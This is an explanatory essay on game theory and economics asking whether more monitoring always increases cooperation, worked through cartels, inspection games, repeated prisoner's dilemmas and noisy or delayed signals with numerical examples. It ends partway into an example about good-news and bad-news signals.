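# Does more monitoring always increase cooperation?

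## What monitoring and cooperation mean here

Monitoring means gathering information about what others do. Cooperation means giving something up to benefit a partner or a group, whether out of goodwill or fear of a penalty. Most people expect monitoring to increase cooperation because people have less to gain from cheating if they think others will notice. Employers act on this expectation when they track attendance, as do companies when they log the actions of their AI agents (AI systems that use tools to act over many steps). It is less clear whether more monitoring always increases cooperation, or whether it can sometimes make matters worse.

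Cartels, groups of firms that secretly agree to keep prices high, give reason to doubt that more monitoring always increases cooperation. Every member could profit by quietly undercutting the rest, so the agreement holds only if the others would find out. Since the economist George Stigler's work in 1964, textbooks and antitrust guidelines have treated openness among members as an aid to collusion. *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2018) describes several cartels that deliberately avoided such openness. Members of a graphite cartel passed round a calculator into which each firm secretly typed its own sales, so that everyone saw only the total. Plasterboard and copper-tube makers sent their numbers to an intermediary that returned only industry totals. These firms were already breaking the law, so a wish to look respectable cannot easily explain why they hid their figures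 from one another.

Sugaya and Wolitzky offer another explanation. Detailed information makes cheating easier to detect and helps a cartel set prices to suit the market, but it also shows each firm when and where cheating would be most profitable. They prove that when firms divide a market by territory, the added temptation to cheat can outweigh both benefits. Their evidence that real cartels hid data for this reason is only suggestive.

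### One game, played once and then repeatedly

A cartel is one case of a social dilemma, a situation in which each party gains by not cooperating although all do better if all cooperate. The standard two-party version is the prisoner's dilemma. Evdokimov and Rahman (2014), in *Cooperative Institutions*, gave it these payoffs in a laboratory experiment:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
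| **You cooperate** | 15 each | 0 for you, 20 for your partner |
| **You defect** | 20 for you, 0 for your partner | 2 each |

If your partner cooperates, you earn 20 points by defecting and 15 by cooperating. If your partner defects, you earn 2 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. You earn more by defecting either way, so two self-interested players end up with 4 points between them when they could have had 30. In a single round, mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which neither player can gain by changing their choice alone.

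Repetition changes this, because a player can respond in the next round to a defection in this one. The discount factor, δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a player gives to the next round relative to the present one. With δ = 0.9, 15 points in the next round are worth 13.5 now. One can also read δ as the probability that there will be a next round. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), John Nash pointed out this equivalence in comments on the first prisoner's dilemma experiment.

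Suppose now that both players follow a trigger strategy: cooperate until the other defects, then defect for ever. A player who keeps cooperating earns 15 in every round, worth 15/(1 − δ) in total. A player who defects at once earns 20 now and 2 in every later round, worth 20 + 2δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

15 ≥ 20(1 − δ) + 2δ, which simplifies to δ ≥ 5/18, or about 0.28.

*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) derives the general version of this threshold, which rises with the temptation to defect. Above the threshold, mutual cooperation and defection in every round are both equilibria of the repeated game, and the calculation does not determine which one the players will reach.

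The calculation assumes that each player sees exactly what the other did. If players learned nothing about each other, not even through their own earnings, a defector would face no consequences and both would defect in every round. Going from no monitoring to complete monitoring therefore raises the best result that patient players can sustain from 2 points each to 15. The disagreement is about cases in between, where monitoring is partial or unreliable. In Evdokimov and Rahman's experiment, subjects never saw their partner's choice, only a shared signal that was good with probability 3/4 if both had cooperated and 1/2 otherwise. Even when both always cooperated, one round in four produced a false alarm, meaning a bad signal when nobody had defected.

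### Five ways to monitor more

"More monitoring" can mean at least five things. Intensity is the share of actions that someone checks, which rises when a ticket inspector goes from checking one passenger in ten to one in five. Frequency is how often information arrives, as when a shop owner looks at the takings daily rather than weekly. Accuracy is how well the information distinguishes cooperation from defection, which a sharper security camera improves. Reporting delay is how long someone holds information back before releasing it in one batch, as when a teacher keeps all the quiz marks until the end of term instead of returning each quiz the next day. Audience is who can see the information, and it widens when a restaurant's hygiene score, once kept in a council office, is displayed on the restaurant's door.

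Intensity and accuracy can move in opposite directions. The inspector who checks twice as many passengers may only glance at each ticket and miss the forgeries. The graphite cartel's calculator gave every member a figure, but the figure was too coarse to identify a cheat.

The numerical game also has a tradeoff between frequency and accuracy. A player who treats a single bad report as proof of defection will be wrong in a quarter of the rounds in which both cooperated. A player who waits for 100 reports can expect about 25 bad ones if both cooperated throughout, and about 50 if either defected throughout. With a cutoff of 37 bad reports, the player will mistake one case for the other less than 1% of the time. But this player gets information less often, and would still miss a single defection during the wait.

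Evdokimov and Rahman varied timing in two ways. In their basic version, each round lasted 0.15 seconds and signals appeared in real time. In the delayed version, signals were held back for 100 rounds, or 15 seconds. In the slow version, each round lasted one second and signals were not delayed. Signals were equally accurate in all three versions.

*Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) shows why the distinction matters in theory. It compares the effects of making players more patient, shortening the rounds, and reporting sooner. When players observe each other perfectly, all three have the same effect. When the signal is noisy, greater patience still always widens the scope for cooperation, but shorter rounds and quicker reports narrow it if the players are already patient.

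Widening the audience can also change the kind of monitoring. Monitoring is public when all players see the same signal and private when each sees their own, as when a firm can only guess from its own falling sales that a rival has cut prices. Private signals make coordination harder, since a player who punishes cannot be sure that the other knows why. But Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2019), in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, found that laboratory subjects sustained cooperation under perfect, noisy public and noisy private monitoring, and used more lenient strategies when there was noise.

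### Who watches, and who punishes

In the numerical game the two players watch each other, but in other cases an overseer watches them. Zefferman (2023), in *Constraints on cooperation shape hierarchical versus distributed structure in human groups*, contrasts cattle raids among the Turkana of East Africa with industrial armies. Turkana raiders watch one another, and men of the same age group beat or exclude a shirker, or take some of his livestock. In an army each officer watches the ranks below. In Zefferman's model, peer monitoring suits groups in which watching is easy and punishing is hard, while hierarchy suits groups in which punishing is easy. His modern example of peer monitoring is Wikipedia, where public edit logs let any volunteer check any other volunteer's edits.

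His model also treats watching and punishing as separate, though people often mean both when they say "monitoring". A programme for government nurses in India shows what can happen when the punishment stops. Banerjee, Glennerster and Duflo report that a non-governmental organisation recorded whether nurses were at work, while the government agreed to punish the worst absentees. Attendance improved dramatically at first. Then local administrators began to excuse all absences, and nurses broke the time clocks. After sixteen months, according to a summary by the research centre J-PAL, absence was no lower in the monitored health centres than in the others. Recording absences did little once nobody acted on the records, although the case is not a clean test because the broken clocks damaged the records too.

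In *Incentives Work*, Duflo, Hanna and Ryan studied Indian schools where more monitoring came with more cooperation. Cameras recorded teachers' attendance daily, pay depended on the record, and absence fell by 21 percentage points relative to comparison schools. The cameras and the pay rule were introduced together, so that figure measures their combined effect, not the effect of the cameras alone.

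Some people cooperate willingly, meaning that they would do so without monitoring or sanctions. The Innovation Growth Lab summarises a field experiment by Nagin and colleagues in which an employer reduced its monitoring of staff who made telephone calls. Some employees cheated much more, and they tended to be the ones who thought the employer unfair or uncaring. Many others cooperated willingly and did not exploit the change at all. Monitoring might itself reduce willing cooperation, an effect that economists call crowding-out.

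### Four outcomes

Whether monitoring increases cooperation also depends on what a study measures. Laboratory experiments usually report the share of choices that are cooperative. Theorists more often calculate the best payoff that players could sustain in equilibrium, but players may not reach that payoff. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled experiments in which players observed each other perfectly. In the first round of each subject's seventh repeated game, 14% of subjects cooperated when cooperation could not be an equilibrium, and only 49% did when it could.

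In Evdokimov and Rahman's experiment, faster reporting lowered the joint payoff attainable in theory but raised actual cooperation. If players respond only to the shared signal and it arrives every round, they can jointly earn at most 20 points in equilibrium, however patient they are. Holding the signals back for 100 rounds makes more than 29 of the possible 30 points attainable. Subjects cooperated about 56% of the time with immediate signals and about 10 percentage points less with delayed ones.

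A third outcome is total welfare, the sum of all players' payoffs minus the cost of monitoring. Perret, Han and colleagues (2025) note in *Disentangling trust from cooperation* that game theorists have traditionally treated checking as free. But a buyer spends time finding out whether goods are genuine, and checking an AI agent may involve simulating the execution of its code. Suppose that a check costs 1 point in the numerical game. Two players who always cooperate and always check keep 14 points each per round. If they check one round in ten, they keep 14.9 on average. They cooperate 100% of the time in both cases, so a study that measured only cooperation would not detect the difference. Total welfare still leaves out people outside the game, such as the customers harmed by a cartel whose members cooperate perfectly.

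Lastly, the overseer's own payoff can move in the opposite direction from total welfare. Suppose a manager receives a tenth of the players' joint points and can move them from mutual defection to mutual cooperation by spending 4 points a round on checks. The checks would raise total welfare from 4 to 26 after their cost, but her share would rise only from 0.4 to 3. That increase does not cover the 4 points she spends, so she is better off not checking. If the overseer keeps the fines, she may instead profit from checks that leave the group as a whole worse off.

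### The claim and four positions on it

The claim that more monitoring always increases cooperation means that, for a given dimension of monitoring and a given outcome, the outcome never falls when monitoring rises along that dimension, all else equal. The outcome may stay flat, but a single genuine case of decline refutes the claim for that pairing. Five dimensions and four outcomes make twenty pairings, and there is no reason to expect the same answer for all of them.

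Kandori (1992), in *The Use of Information in Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, proved that under certain conditions, the set of payoffs that players can sustain in equilibrium expands as a public signal becomes more accurate. Intuitively, players who share a more accurate signal can always agree to act as though it were less accurate, so the extra accuracy cannot hurt them. This reasoning requires a public signal, because nobody can make a player with private information act as though that information were less accurate. Kamada and Kominers (2010), in *Information can wreck cooperation*, constructed a game with private monitoring in which better information about what the opponent can observe shrinks the set of attainable payoffs.

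The words "all else equal" rule out some apparent counterexamples. In the evolutionary model of *Voting by Hands Promotes Institutionalised Monitoring in Indirect Reciprocity* (2016), a population that judges reputations by a mild rule settles on infrequent monitoring and high cooperation, while one with a stern rule settles on frequent monitoring and only middling cooperation. Because the rule differs along with the monitoring, the comparison does not show that more monitoring reduced cooperation. Patience must also stay fixed, because the strength of players' incentives depends jointly on how precisely they monitor and how heavily they discount the future (Sugaya and Wolitzky, *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, 2023).

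Researchers have defended four broad positions:

- Deterrence: more monitoring makes detection likelier and defection costlier, so cooperation rises, or at worst stays where it was.
- Harm from frequent, noisy signals: players who react to every unreliable report end up punishing partners who cooperated, and cooperation suffers.
- Displacement of willing cooperation: people who would have cooperated unwatched do less of it once someone checks on them.
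- Sufficiency of occasional checks: cooperation needs enough information relative to the players' patience, a condition that Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Repeated Games with Many Players*, make precise for large groups, and checks beyond that point mostly add cost.

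## The case that more monitoring brings more cooperation

In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the economist Gary Becker assumed that potential offenders weigh the gain from an offence against the expected punishment. Suppose a train passenger gains g = 10 by travelling without a ticket, and an inspector checks a share p of passengers and charges those without tickets a fine of F = 50. Cheating costs the passenger pF on average, so he buys a ticket when pF is greater than g, or when p is above 10/50 = 0.2. He therefore cheats if the inspector checks one passenger in ten but buys a ticket if she checks one in four, and checking everyone would have no further effect on him.

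Extra checks have a more gradual effect on a crowd, because people differ in how much they stand to gain by cheating. If gains are spread evenly between 0 and 40, a checking rate of 0.2 deters a quarter of the passengers, 0.4 deters half, and 0.8 deters all of them. Compliance rises with the checking rate until everyone complies, and an additional check never gives anyone a reason to start cheating.

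Mistakes by the inspector weaken this result, but more checks still favour compliance as long as the inspector is more likely to fine a cheat than an honest passenger. Suppose a check leads to a fine with probability 0.9 for a cheat and 0.1 for an honest passenger. Because honest passengers also expect to pay some fines, only the difference between the two probabilities deters cheating. The passenger complies when p × (0.9 − 0.1) × 50 exceeds 10, so the threshold for p rises from 0.2 to 0.25.

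Becker also noticed that deterrence depends only on the chance of being caught multiplied by the fine. An authority could raise the fine to 500, check just over 2% of passengers and get the same compliance at much lower cost, at least if offenders can pay. This calculation assumes that passengers respond only to money, and that those who would have bought a ticket anyway do not mind the inspector.

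### An inspector who also chooses

Becker's calculation takes the checking rate as given, but a real inspector may skip a check that is not worth her while. Say that a check costs her 6 and that an offence she misses costs her 20, while the fines go to the treasury. The payoffs are then:

| | Inspector checks | Inspector does not check |
|---|---|---|
| **Passenger cheats** | Passenger −40, inspector −6 | Passenger 10, inspector −20 |
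| **Passenger pays** | Passenger 0, inspector −6 | Passenger 0, inspector 0 |

If the inspector always checked, the passenger would always pay, so her checks would be wasted and she would stop. He would then start cheating, and she would want to check again. In the only equilibrium of this "inspection game", both choose at random. The passenger will randomize only if cheating and paying are equally good for him, which requires a checking rate of 10/50 = 0.2. The inspector will randomize only if a check costs as much as she expects to lose without it, which requires a violation rate of 6/20 = 0.3.

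The violation rate therefore depends on the inspector's costs and benefits, and the passenger's gain and fine do not enter into it. If the authority doubles the fine to 100, the inspector halves her checking rate to 0.1 and passengers go on cheating 30% of the time. If a new ticket scanner halves the cost of a check, violations fall to 15% although the inspector checks as often as before. (An inspector who kept the fines would gain more from each catch when the fine rose, and violations would then fall.)

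At a given fine, more checks make cheating less attractive, but comparing railway lines with different fines could hide this effect. If inspectors check less on some lines because the fines there are high, the low-fine lines could have twice as many checks and the same amount of cheating. A researcher who compared the lines might then wrongly conclude that checks do not deter.

An inspector does much better if she can commit to a checking rate. If she commits to a rate slightly above 0.2, everyone pays, and the checks cost her about 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 per passenger. Without commitment, she loses an average of 6 per passenger whether she checks or not. Once everyone pays, though, each check looks like a waste of money, so she needs something to hold her to the plan, such as a lottery that picks the carriages or a budget that she can spend only on checks. With commitment, the fine matters again,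 because doubling it halves the number of checks she needs.

### Partners who watch each other

Partners in a long relationship can cooperate without an inspector, because a defector stands to lose the other's future cooperation. Kandori (2006), in *Repeated Games*, explains the general result, known as the folk theorem. Self-interested players who interact repeatedly can sustain any mutually beneficial outcome in equilibrium, provided they are patient enough and find out about defections.

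How soon must they find out? In the numerical game from the previous section, where mutual cooperation pays 15 each per round, the trigger strategy works if δ is at least 5/18 and players see each other's choices after every round. Now let them see the choices only once every T rounds, with nothing in their earnings to give a defector away sooner. The best time to start cheating is just after a report, when T rounds remain before the next. The cheat earns 20 in each of those rounds and 2 in every round after that. Expressed as an average per round, with later rounds discounted, cooperation is at least as good when

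15 ≥ 20(1 − δ^T) + 2δ^T, which simplifies to δ^T ≥ 5/18.

With δ = 0.9, the longest workable gap between reports is 12 rounds, since 0.9¹² is 0.282 and 0.9¹³ is 0.254, which is too low. Players with δ = 0.99 can wait 127 rounds, while players with δ = 0.5 need a report every round.

At δ = 0.9, a report every round and a report every twelfth round support the same best payoff of 15 per player. More frequent reports still give the players a margin of safety. If the payoff from defecting on a cooperator rose from 20 to 25, the longest gap between reports that can sustain cooperation would shrink from 12 rounds to 7. Partners who report every twelfth round could then no longer sustain cooperation, while those who report every round would be unaffected.

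### More accurate signals

All this assumes that any report that arrives is correct. Evdokimov and Rahman's noisy signal was good with probability 0.75 after mutual cooperation and 0.5 otherwise. A hypothetical second signal is good with probability 0.9 after mutual cooperation and 0.4 otherwise. Randomly replacing a fifth of its good signals with bad ones, and three-tenths of its bad signals with good ones, would turn it into the first signal. The statistician David Blackwell called one signal more informative than another if adding noise in this way, without regard to what the players did, can turn the one into the other.

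Kandori (1992) used this definition of accuracy to prove that, for any fixed discount factor, a more accurate public signal never shrinks the set of sustainable payoffs.

The proof describes an equilibrium by the average payoff players expect from then on after each signal. They are deterred from defecting because they expect more after a good signal than after a bad one. Players who get the better signal can replace the old payoffs with mixtures of them. For example, the new payoff after a good signal can be 0.8 of the old good-signal payoff plus 0.2 of the old bad-signal payoff, and the new payoff after a bad signal can be 0.3 of the old good-signal payoff plus 0.7 of the old bad-signal payoff. Each action then leads to the same expected future payoff as before, so incentives don't change. But the gap between the two new payoffs is half as wide, so a milder punishment deters defection equally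 well.

Milder punishment helps because false alarms trigger it too. Let q be the probability of a bad signal when both players cooperate, and b the probability when one defects. Defecting gains 5 points, so the punishment L that follows a bad signal must satisfy (b − q)L ≥ 5 to deter it. Players who always cooperate are still punished with probability q, so each loses at least 5q/(b − q) points a round. With the experimental signal, the minimum loss is 5 × 0.25/0.25 = 5, which leaves 10 of the 15 points. With the better signal, it is 5 × 0.1/0.5 = 1, which leaves 14. At δ = 0.9, the best joint payoff therefore rises from 20 points to 28.

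The theorem requires a public signal and applies only to equilibria in pure strategies, in which players do not choose at random. Kim and Obara (2023), in *Asymptotic Value of Monitoring Structures in Stochastic Games*, point out that the change of signal must also leave expected payoffs the same. This condition needs some care when a player's earnings are themselves the signal, as when a firm infers a rival's behaviour from its own profit.

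The theorem also requires players to face the same game every round. Firms whose market moves between booms and slumps do not, and Kim and Obara cite a counterexample from Kim's earlier work in which a more informative signal does not enlarge the set of equilibrium payoffs in such a changing game. They prove that the theorem's conclusion still holds in the limit as players become very patient. They also show that very patient players can do at least as well with a superior signal that arrives only occasionally as with an inferior one that arrives every round, even though Blackwell's definition does not generally rank those two signals. Such players can wait for the superior signal and ignore the rounds in between.

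Better information about future conditions is different from better monitoring. Kim and Obara describe a result by Kloosterman in which players observe each other's actions perfectly, but a more informative public forecast of the next round's conditions can shrink the set of payoffs they can sustain.

### How accuracy and patience combine

Kandori's theorem ranks signals without measuring how much cooperation each allows. Sugaya and Wolitzky's 2023 paper provides a limit that applies to both public and private monitoring. In any equilibrium of the repeated game, and for any way a player might deviate,

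gain from deviating ≤ √[ δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × payoff variance ].

The gain is what the player would get in the current round by deviating, averaged over the course of the game. Detectability measures how far the deviation shifts the probabilities of the signals. It is the square of the proportional change in each signal's probability, averaged over the signals that cooperation would produce. Detectability is 1/3 for Evdokimov and Rahman's signal and about 2.8 for the better signal above. Payoff variance measures how much the player's payoff varies over the course of play. It matters because future rewards and punishments can deter a player only if her payoffs vary.

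Sugaya and Wolitzky apply the limit to a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 1 each, mutual defection pays 0, and a lone defector gets 2 while the partner loses 1. Each player's action produces its own signal, which is correct with probability π. If s is the discounted share of rounds in which both cooperate, their inequality becomes

s ≤ K(1 − s), where K = (5/2) × δ/(1 − δ) × (2π − 1)²/[π(1 − π)].

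Solving for s gives a ceiling of K/(1 + K) on mutual cooperation:

| Signal correct | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% of the time | 9% | 48% | 91% |
| 60% of the time | 29% | 79% | 98% |
| 75% of the time | 77% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 90% of the time | 95% | 99.4% | 99.9% |

The ceiling rises with accuracy at every level of patience, as the deterrence view predicts. Impatient players gain the most, while for players with δ = 0.99, improving accuracy from 75% to 90% raises the ceiling by less than half a percentage point.

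These figures are upper limits, and actual players may cooperate far less. Still, the limit is fairly tight. Sugaya and Wolitzky also prove a near-converse for the case where each player has a separate public signal. If detectability is large enough relative to 1 − δ, and no signal is extremely rare, players can sustain almost every payoff that improves on the equilibria of the one-shot game. The upper limit holds no matter who sees which signals, because they derived it for an especially favourable arrangement, in which a neutral mediator collects all the signals and privately advises each player what to do.

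### When a less sensitive signal helps

Kandori and the economist Ichiro Obara later found an exception. *Less is More* (2003; published in a journal in 2006) presents a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the set of equilibrium payoffs expands as the public signal becomes less sensitive to the players' actions. In the limit, the players achieve full efficiency.

In *Efficiency in Repeated Games Revisited*, Kandori and Obara (2006) studied private strategies, in which a player's behaviour depends on her own past actions as well as on the public signals. They found that these strategies sometimes make better use of the same information than strategies based on the signals alone. Their equilibrium strategy for the prisoner's dilemma has two states, and a player's best strategy does not depend on which state the other player is in.

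We can work out a strategy of this kind for the numerical game. Let δ = 0.9, and let the shared signal be bad with probability 0.1 if both players cooperate, 0.3 if one defects and 0.9 if both do. By the false-alarm formula, pure strategies can give the players at most 12.5 points each. If the signal becomes less sensitive, with 0.3 cut to 0.1, a lone defection no longer changes the chance of a bad signal, and no pure strategy can sustain mutual cooperation. At most, the players could hope to average 10 points each by taking turns defecting.

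With a private strategy they can do better. Each player starts in a friendly state, in which she cooperates about 94% of the time and secretly defects the rest. She ignores a bad signal if she cooperated that round. If she defected, she takes a bad signal as evidence against her partner, because it is then nine times as likely if the partner defected too, and she switches to a hostile state in which she defects every round. After each good signal in that state, she returns to the friendly state with a probability of about 2.5%.

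With these probabilities, her partner does equally well by cooperating or defecting whichever state she is in, so he cannot gain by departing from the same plan. Each player earns about 13.5 points a round, more than they could earn with pure strategies even with the more sensitive signal.

Her secret defections, like the test purchases shops use to check on their staff, let her learn something about her partner that she could not learn by cooperating. The more sensitive signal would make this test less reliable, because her own defection would produce a bad signal 30% of the time even against an honest partner, and she would punish him wrongly three times as often. The same type of plan would then earn each player only about 11.2 points.

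The assumption that players use only pure strategies fails here. Kandori's proof mixes promises that both players can read from the shared signal, whereas here each player's next move also depends on her own secret action. Blackwell's definition also does not rank the two signals in this example, because any noise that completely hid a lone defector would also hide a pair of defectors.

The exception is fragile in practice because the secret defection rate must match the players' patience. At δ = 0.99, it would have to be about 0.5% instead of 6%. If a player misjudged her partner's patience, her defection rate would no longer leave him indifferent, and the plan would fail. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (2025) examines more generally which equilibria are robust to changes in the discount factor. Requiring robustness makes random choices hard to enforce, and random choices matter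 more as monitoring worsens. The requirement therefore narrows the possibilities more under poor monitoring than under perfect monitoring, which further supports monitoring well.

### When perfect monitoring is worse

Private monitoring provides a second exception. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2013), in *Perfect Versus Imperfect Monitoring in Repeated Games*, constructed a game in which two players earn more when one of them sees the other's actions only imperfectly. The players are very impatient, with δ = 1/6. Player 1 chooses a column and player 2 a row, and each cell lists player 1's payoff first:

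| | Player 1 plays U | Player 1 plays D | Player 1 plays T | Player 1 plays B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 2 plays L** | 2, 2 | 3, 0 | 0, 3 | 0, −3 |
| **Player 2 plays M** | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | 6, −3 | 0, 3 |
| **Player 2 plays R** | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −6, −3 | 0, 3 |

Only U with L gives the pair more than 3 points in total. But player 1 can gain a point by playing D instead of U, so she needs a reward for choosing U. The reward has to come quickly, because she cares so little about later rounds. The only reward large enough is T with M in the next round, where she gets 6 points and player 2 loses 3.

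With perfect monitoring, player 2 sees U and knows that the reward is likely to follow. The reward only works if it follows U with probability at least 3/5. At that probability, player 2 expects at most 0 from playing M and at least 3/5 from playing L, so he plays L and player 1 never gets her reward. Even a mediator who remembers everything and advises each player privately cannot raise the pair's payoff above 3 points per round.

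Sugaya and Wolitzky then make player 2's signals less precise. After U he always gets the signal m, and after any other action by player 1 he gets m or r with equal probability. In odd rounds, player 1 plays U a third of the time and D two-thirds of the time, while player 2 plays L. In the next round, player 1 follows U with T and D with B, and player 2 plays M if he saw m and R if he saw r. When he sees m, player 1 is equally likely to have played U or D. If he plays M, he therefore loses 3 points half the time and gains 3 the other half, and no other choice would do better on average. So he is willing to play M, which rewards player 1 for U, and together they average 23/7 (about 3.29) points per round.

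The gain from imperfect monitoring is just under 10% in a game designed to show such a gain, whose players value the next round at a sixth of the current one. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that the gain mostly disappears when the players are moderately patient and have a mediator who remembers past advice. If the mediator remembers only past actions, imperfect monitoring can help even very patient players. In their four-player example, imperfect monitoring raises the highest total payoff from at most 78 to nearly 100.

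Sugaya and Wolitzky (2025), in *Non-Recursive Dynamic Incentives*, examine the related question of how much players can gain if a mediator keeps noisy signals secret instead of publishing them. Secrecy can help because players who know less have fewer ways to exploit what they know, and because the mediator can pool many rounds of evidence before acting. But judging many rounds at once requires larger rewards and punishments, which nearly offsets the benefit of pooling. As players become more patient, the shortfall from full efficiency shrinks at essentially the same rate with public signals as with secret ones.

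That result requires signals that distinguish one player's defection from another's. With such signals, the players can punish a suspected defector by shifting future payoffs to the other player, so little is lost overall. In Evdokimov and Rahman's game, a bad report is equally likely whichever player defected, so any punishment has to fall on both. That is why, in theory, sufficiently patient players can gain so much from delayed reports in their game.

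## The case that frequent, noisy monitoring undermines cooperation

When players cannot tell which of them defected, they must either punish each other or let defection go unpunished. Abreu and colleagues worked out how much honest partners lose as a result. In equilibrium neither player defects, and both know this, so they know that every bad report is a false alarm. They must still punish each other, because otherwise a defector would have nothing to fear and both would soon defect.

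### The price of a false alarm

The loss depends on how tempting it is to defect and on how strongly a bad report indicates defection. The temptation, g, is the number of points a player gains in the current round by defecting on a cooperator, which is 20 − 15 = 5 in the numerical game. The strength of the evidence, l, is how many times more likely a bad report is after one player defects than after both cooperate. With Evdokimov and Rahman's signal, l is 2, because one player's defection raises the chance of a bad report from 1/4 to 1/2.

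The previous section showed that a punishment strong enough to deter defection lowers honest players' payoffs by at least 5q/(b − q) points a round, where q is the chance of a bad report when both cooperate and b the chance when one defects. If we write g for the 5-point temptation to defect and l for the ratio b/q, this minimum loss becomes g/(l − 1). The best payoff they can sustain is therefore the cooperative payoff minus g/(l − 1), which here is 15 − 5/(2 − 1) = 10. The loss grows in proportion to the temptation and shrinks quickly as the signal becomes more informative, to 2.5 points when l is 3 and 0.5 points when l is 11. If l is below about 1.4, the loss exceeds the 13 points that separate mutual cooperation from mutual defection, and players cannot sustain cooperation however patient they are.

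The severity of the punishment does not appear in the formula. Suppose that δ is 699/700, as in Evdokimov and Rahman's experiment, so that a game lasts 700 rounds on average. To deter defection, each bad report must reduce a player's payoff in later rounds by 20 points on average. Under permanent mutual defection, each player would lose 8 points a round for the rest of the game, or about 5,600 points. The players can therefore switch to permanent defection after only 0.36% of bad reports, chosen by a lottery whose result both can see. A milder punishment after every bad report would reduce their payoffs by just as much on average.

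The players' patience, δ, affects only whether they have a large enough punishment available. For that, δ must be at least 5/18 when they see each other's choices and at least 5/7 with the noisy signal. Above 5/7, more patience does not lift the payoff above 10 as long as a report arrives, and the players respond to it, in every round.

### One threat for several rounds

Now suppose that an outsider holds the reports back and releases them in blocks of T. The players cooperate throughout each block. If every report in the block is bad, they switch to permanent defection with some probability. Otherwise, they start a new block and ignore the earlier reports.

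When both players cooperate for five rounds, the chance of five bad reports is (1/4)⁵, or 1 in 1,024. Defecting in any one round doubles that chance, and so doubles the punishment a player expects. To deter defection, this increase must be worth 5 points, so players who cooperate also expect to lose 5 points to false alarms. But they now lose those points once per block instead of once per round, which is about 1 point a round. In general, delay cuts the expected loss per round from g/(l − 1) to about 1/T of that.

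A single threat can deter defection in all five rounds because defecting repeatedly is even less attractive than defecting once. Each defection doubles the chance of an all-bad block, so three defections multiply that chance by eight but only triple the gain. Evdokimov and Rahman prove that if this rule deters one defection, it deters any combination of them.

After an adjustment for discounting, the payoff in the numerical game is 15 − 5(1 − δ)/(1 − δᵀ). With δ = 699/700, the results are as follows:

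| Rounds per block | Chance of an all-bad block if both cooperate | Required chance of permanent defection after one | Payoff per player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 4 | 0.4% | 10.00 |
| 2 | 1 in 16 | 1.1% | 12.50 |
| 3 | 1 in 64 | 4.1% | 13.33 |
| 4 | 1 in 256 | 16% | 13.75 |
| 5 | 1 in 1,024 | 61% | 14.00 |
| 6 | 1 in 4,096 | 243% | not sustainable |

Honest players fall into permanent defection by mistake about once in 1,100 rounds when reports come every round, compared with about once in 8,300 rounds when reports come in five-round blocks.

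The scheme breaks down at six rounds because an all-bad block is so rare that even guaranteed punishment would not deter defection. Under this rule, longer blocks work only if players are far more patient. Evdokimov and Rahman calculate that a block of 20 rounds, which lasted three seconds in their experiment, would work only if players expected the game to last more than 1,000 years.

A less lenient rule avoids the problem. Suppose the players punish when more than half of the reports in a 20-round block are bad. At δ = 699/700, the required chance of permanent defection is then only about 36%, and each player earns about 14.4 of the possible 15 points. The cutoff has to suit the length of the block. In a 100-round block, honest players would almost never see more than 50 bad reports, and one extra defection would hardly change that, so the threat would not deter defection. If they instead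 punish with a probability of about 72% when 37 or more reports are bad, the threat does deter defection, and each player earns about 14.7 points.

### Patience, reporting and reaction time

When players observe each other perfectly, becoming more patient, receiving reports sooner and being able to change actions sooner all have the same effect on cooperation. In the previous section's example, a report every T rounds supported cooperation if δᵀ was at least 5/18. More patience (a higher δ) and more frequent reports (a lower T) both raise δᵀ. The same condition applies if players receive reports every round but can change their actions only every T rounds.

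With noisy signals, the three changes have different effects. Greater patience gives more weight to future punishments without changing the evidence in each report. Any threat that deterred before still deters, and players can use the lottery to soften it if it is now stronger than necessary. They can also use threats that were too weak before. If the average game in the example lasted about 1,700 rounds instead of 700, six-round blocks would become workable and the payoff would rise to about 14.2.

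Faster reporting spreads the same evidence over more decisions. Players who receive five reports together can reserve punishment for a pattern that honest players rarely produce. If the same reports arrive one at a time and the players respond to each, they must make punishment possible after every bad one. Their payoff falls from 14 to 10, although the number and accuracy of the reports are unchanged. This result does not contradict Kandori's theorem, because the theorem compares more and less accurate signals that arrive at the same times.

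Shortening the period for which actions are fixed also lowers the payoff, for a slightly different reason. Suppose players see every report but can change their actions only every two rounds. A player who defects must then defect in both rounds, which raises the chance of two bad reports from 1/16 to 1/4. The ratio l is now 4 instead of 2, and the payoff is 15 − 5/3, or about 13.3. If players can change their actions every round, the payoff drops to 10. Fixing actions gives a higher payoff than delaying reports over the same two rounds (13.3 against 12.5), because a player who can change his action can defect in just one round and leave only half as much evidence.

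Less patient players, however, may need prompt reports. At δ = 0.8, the players in the example can cooperate if reports arrive every round but not if they arrive every second round, because they discount the delayed punishment too heavily. Even patient players cannot wait indefinitely for reports. At δ = 699/700, the previous section's condition allows a gap of at most about 900 rounds, even if the reports are perfectly accurate.

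### Bad news and good news

The reports discussed so far arrive on a schedule, but many signals are events that may not happen in a given week. Abreu and colleagues studied the case where these events are bad news, such as accidents, which become more frequent when someone shirks, and the case where they are good news, such as sales, which become less frequent.

Sannikov and Skrzypacz (2010) illustrate the difference with a numerical example of a partnership in *The Role of Information in Repeated Games with Frequent Actions*. If both partners work, each earns 2 per unit of time, say a month. A partner who shirks while the other works earns 4, so the gain from shirking, g, is 2. If both shirk, they earn nothing.

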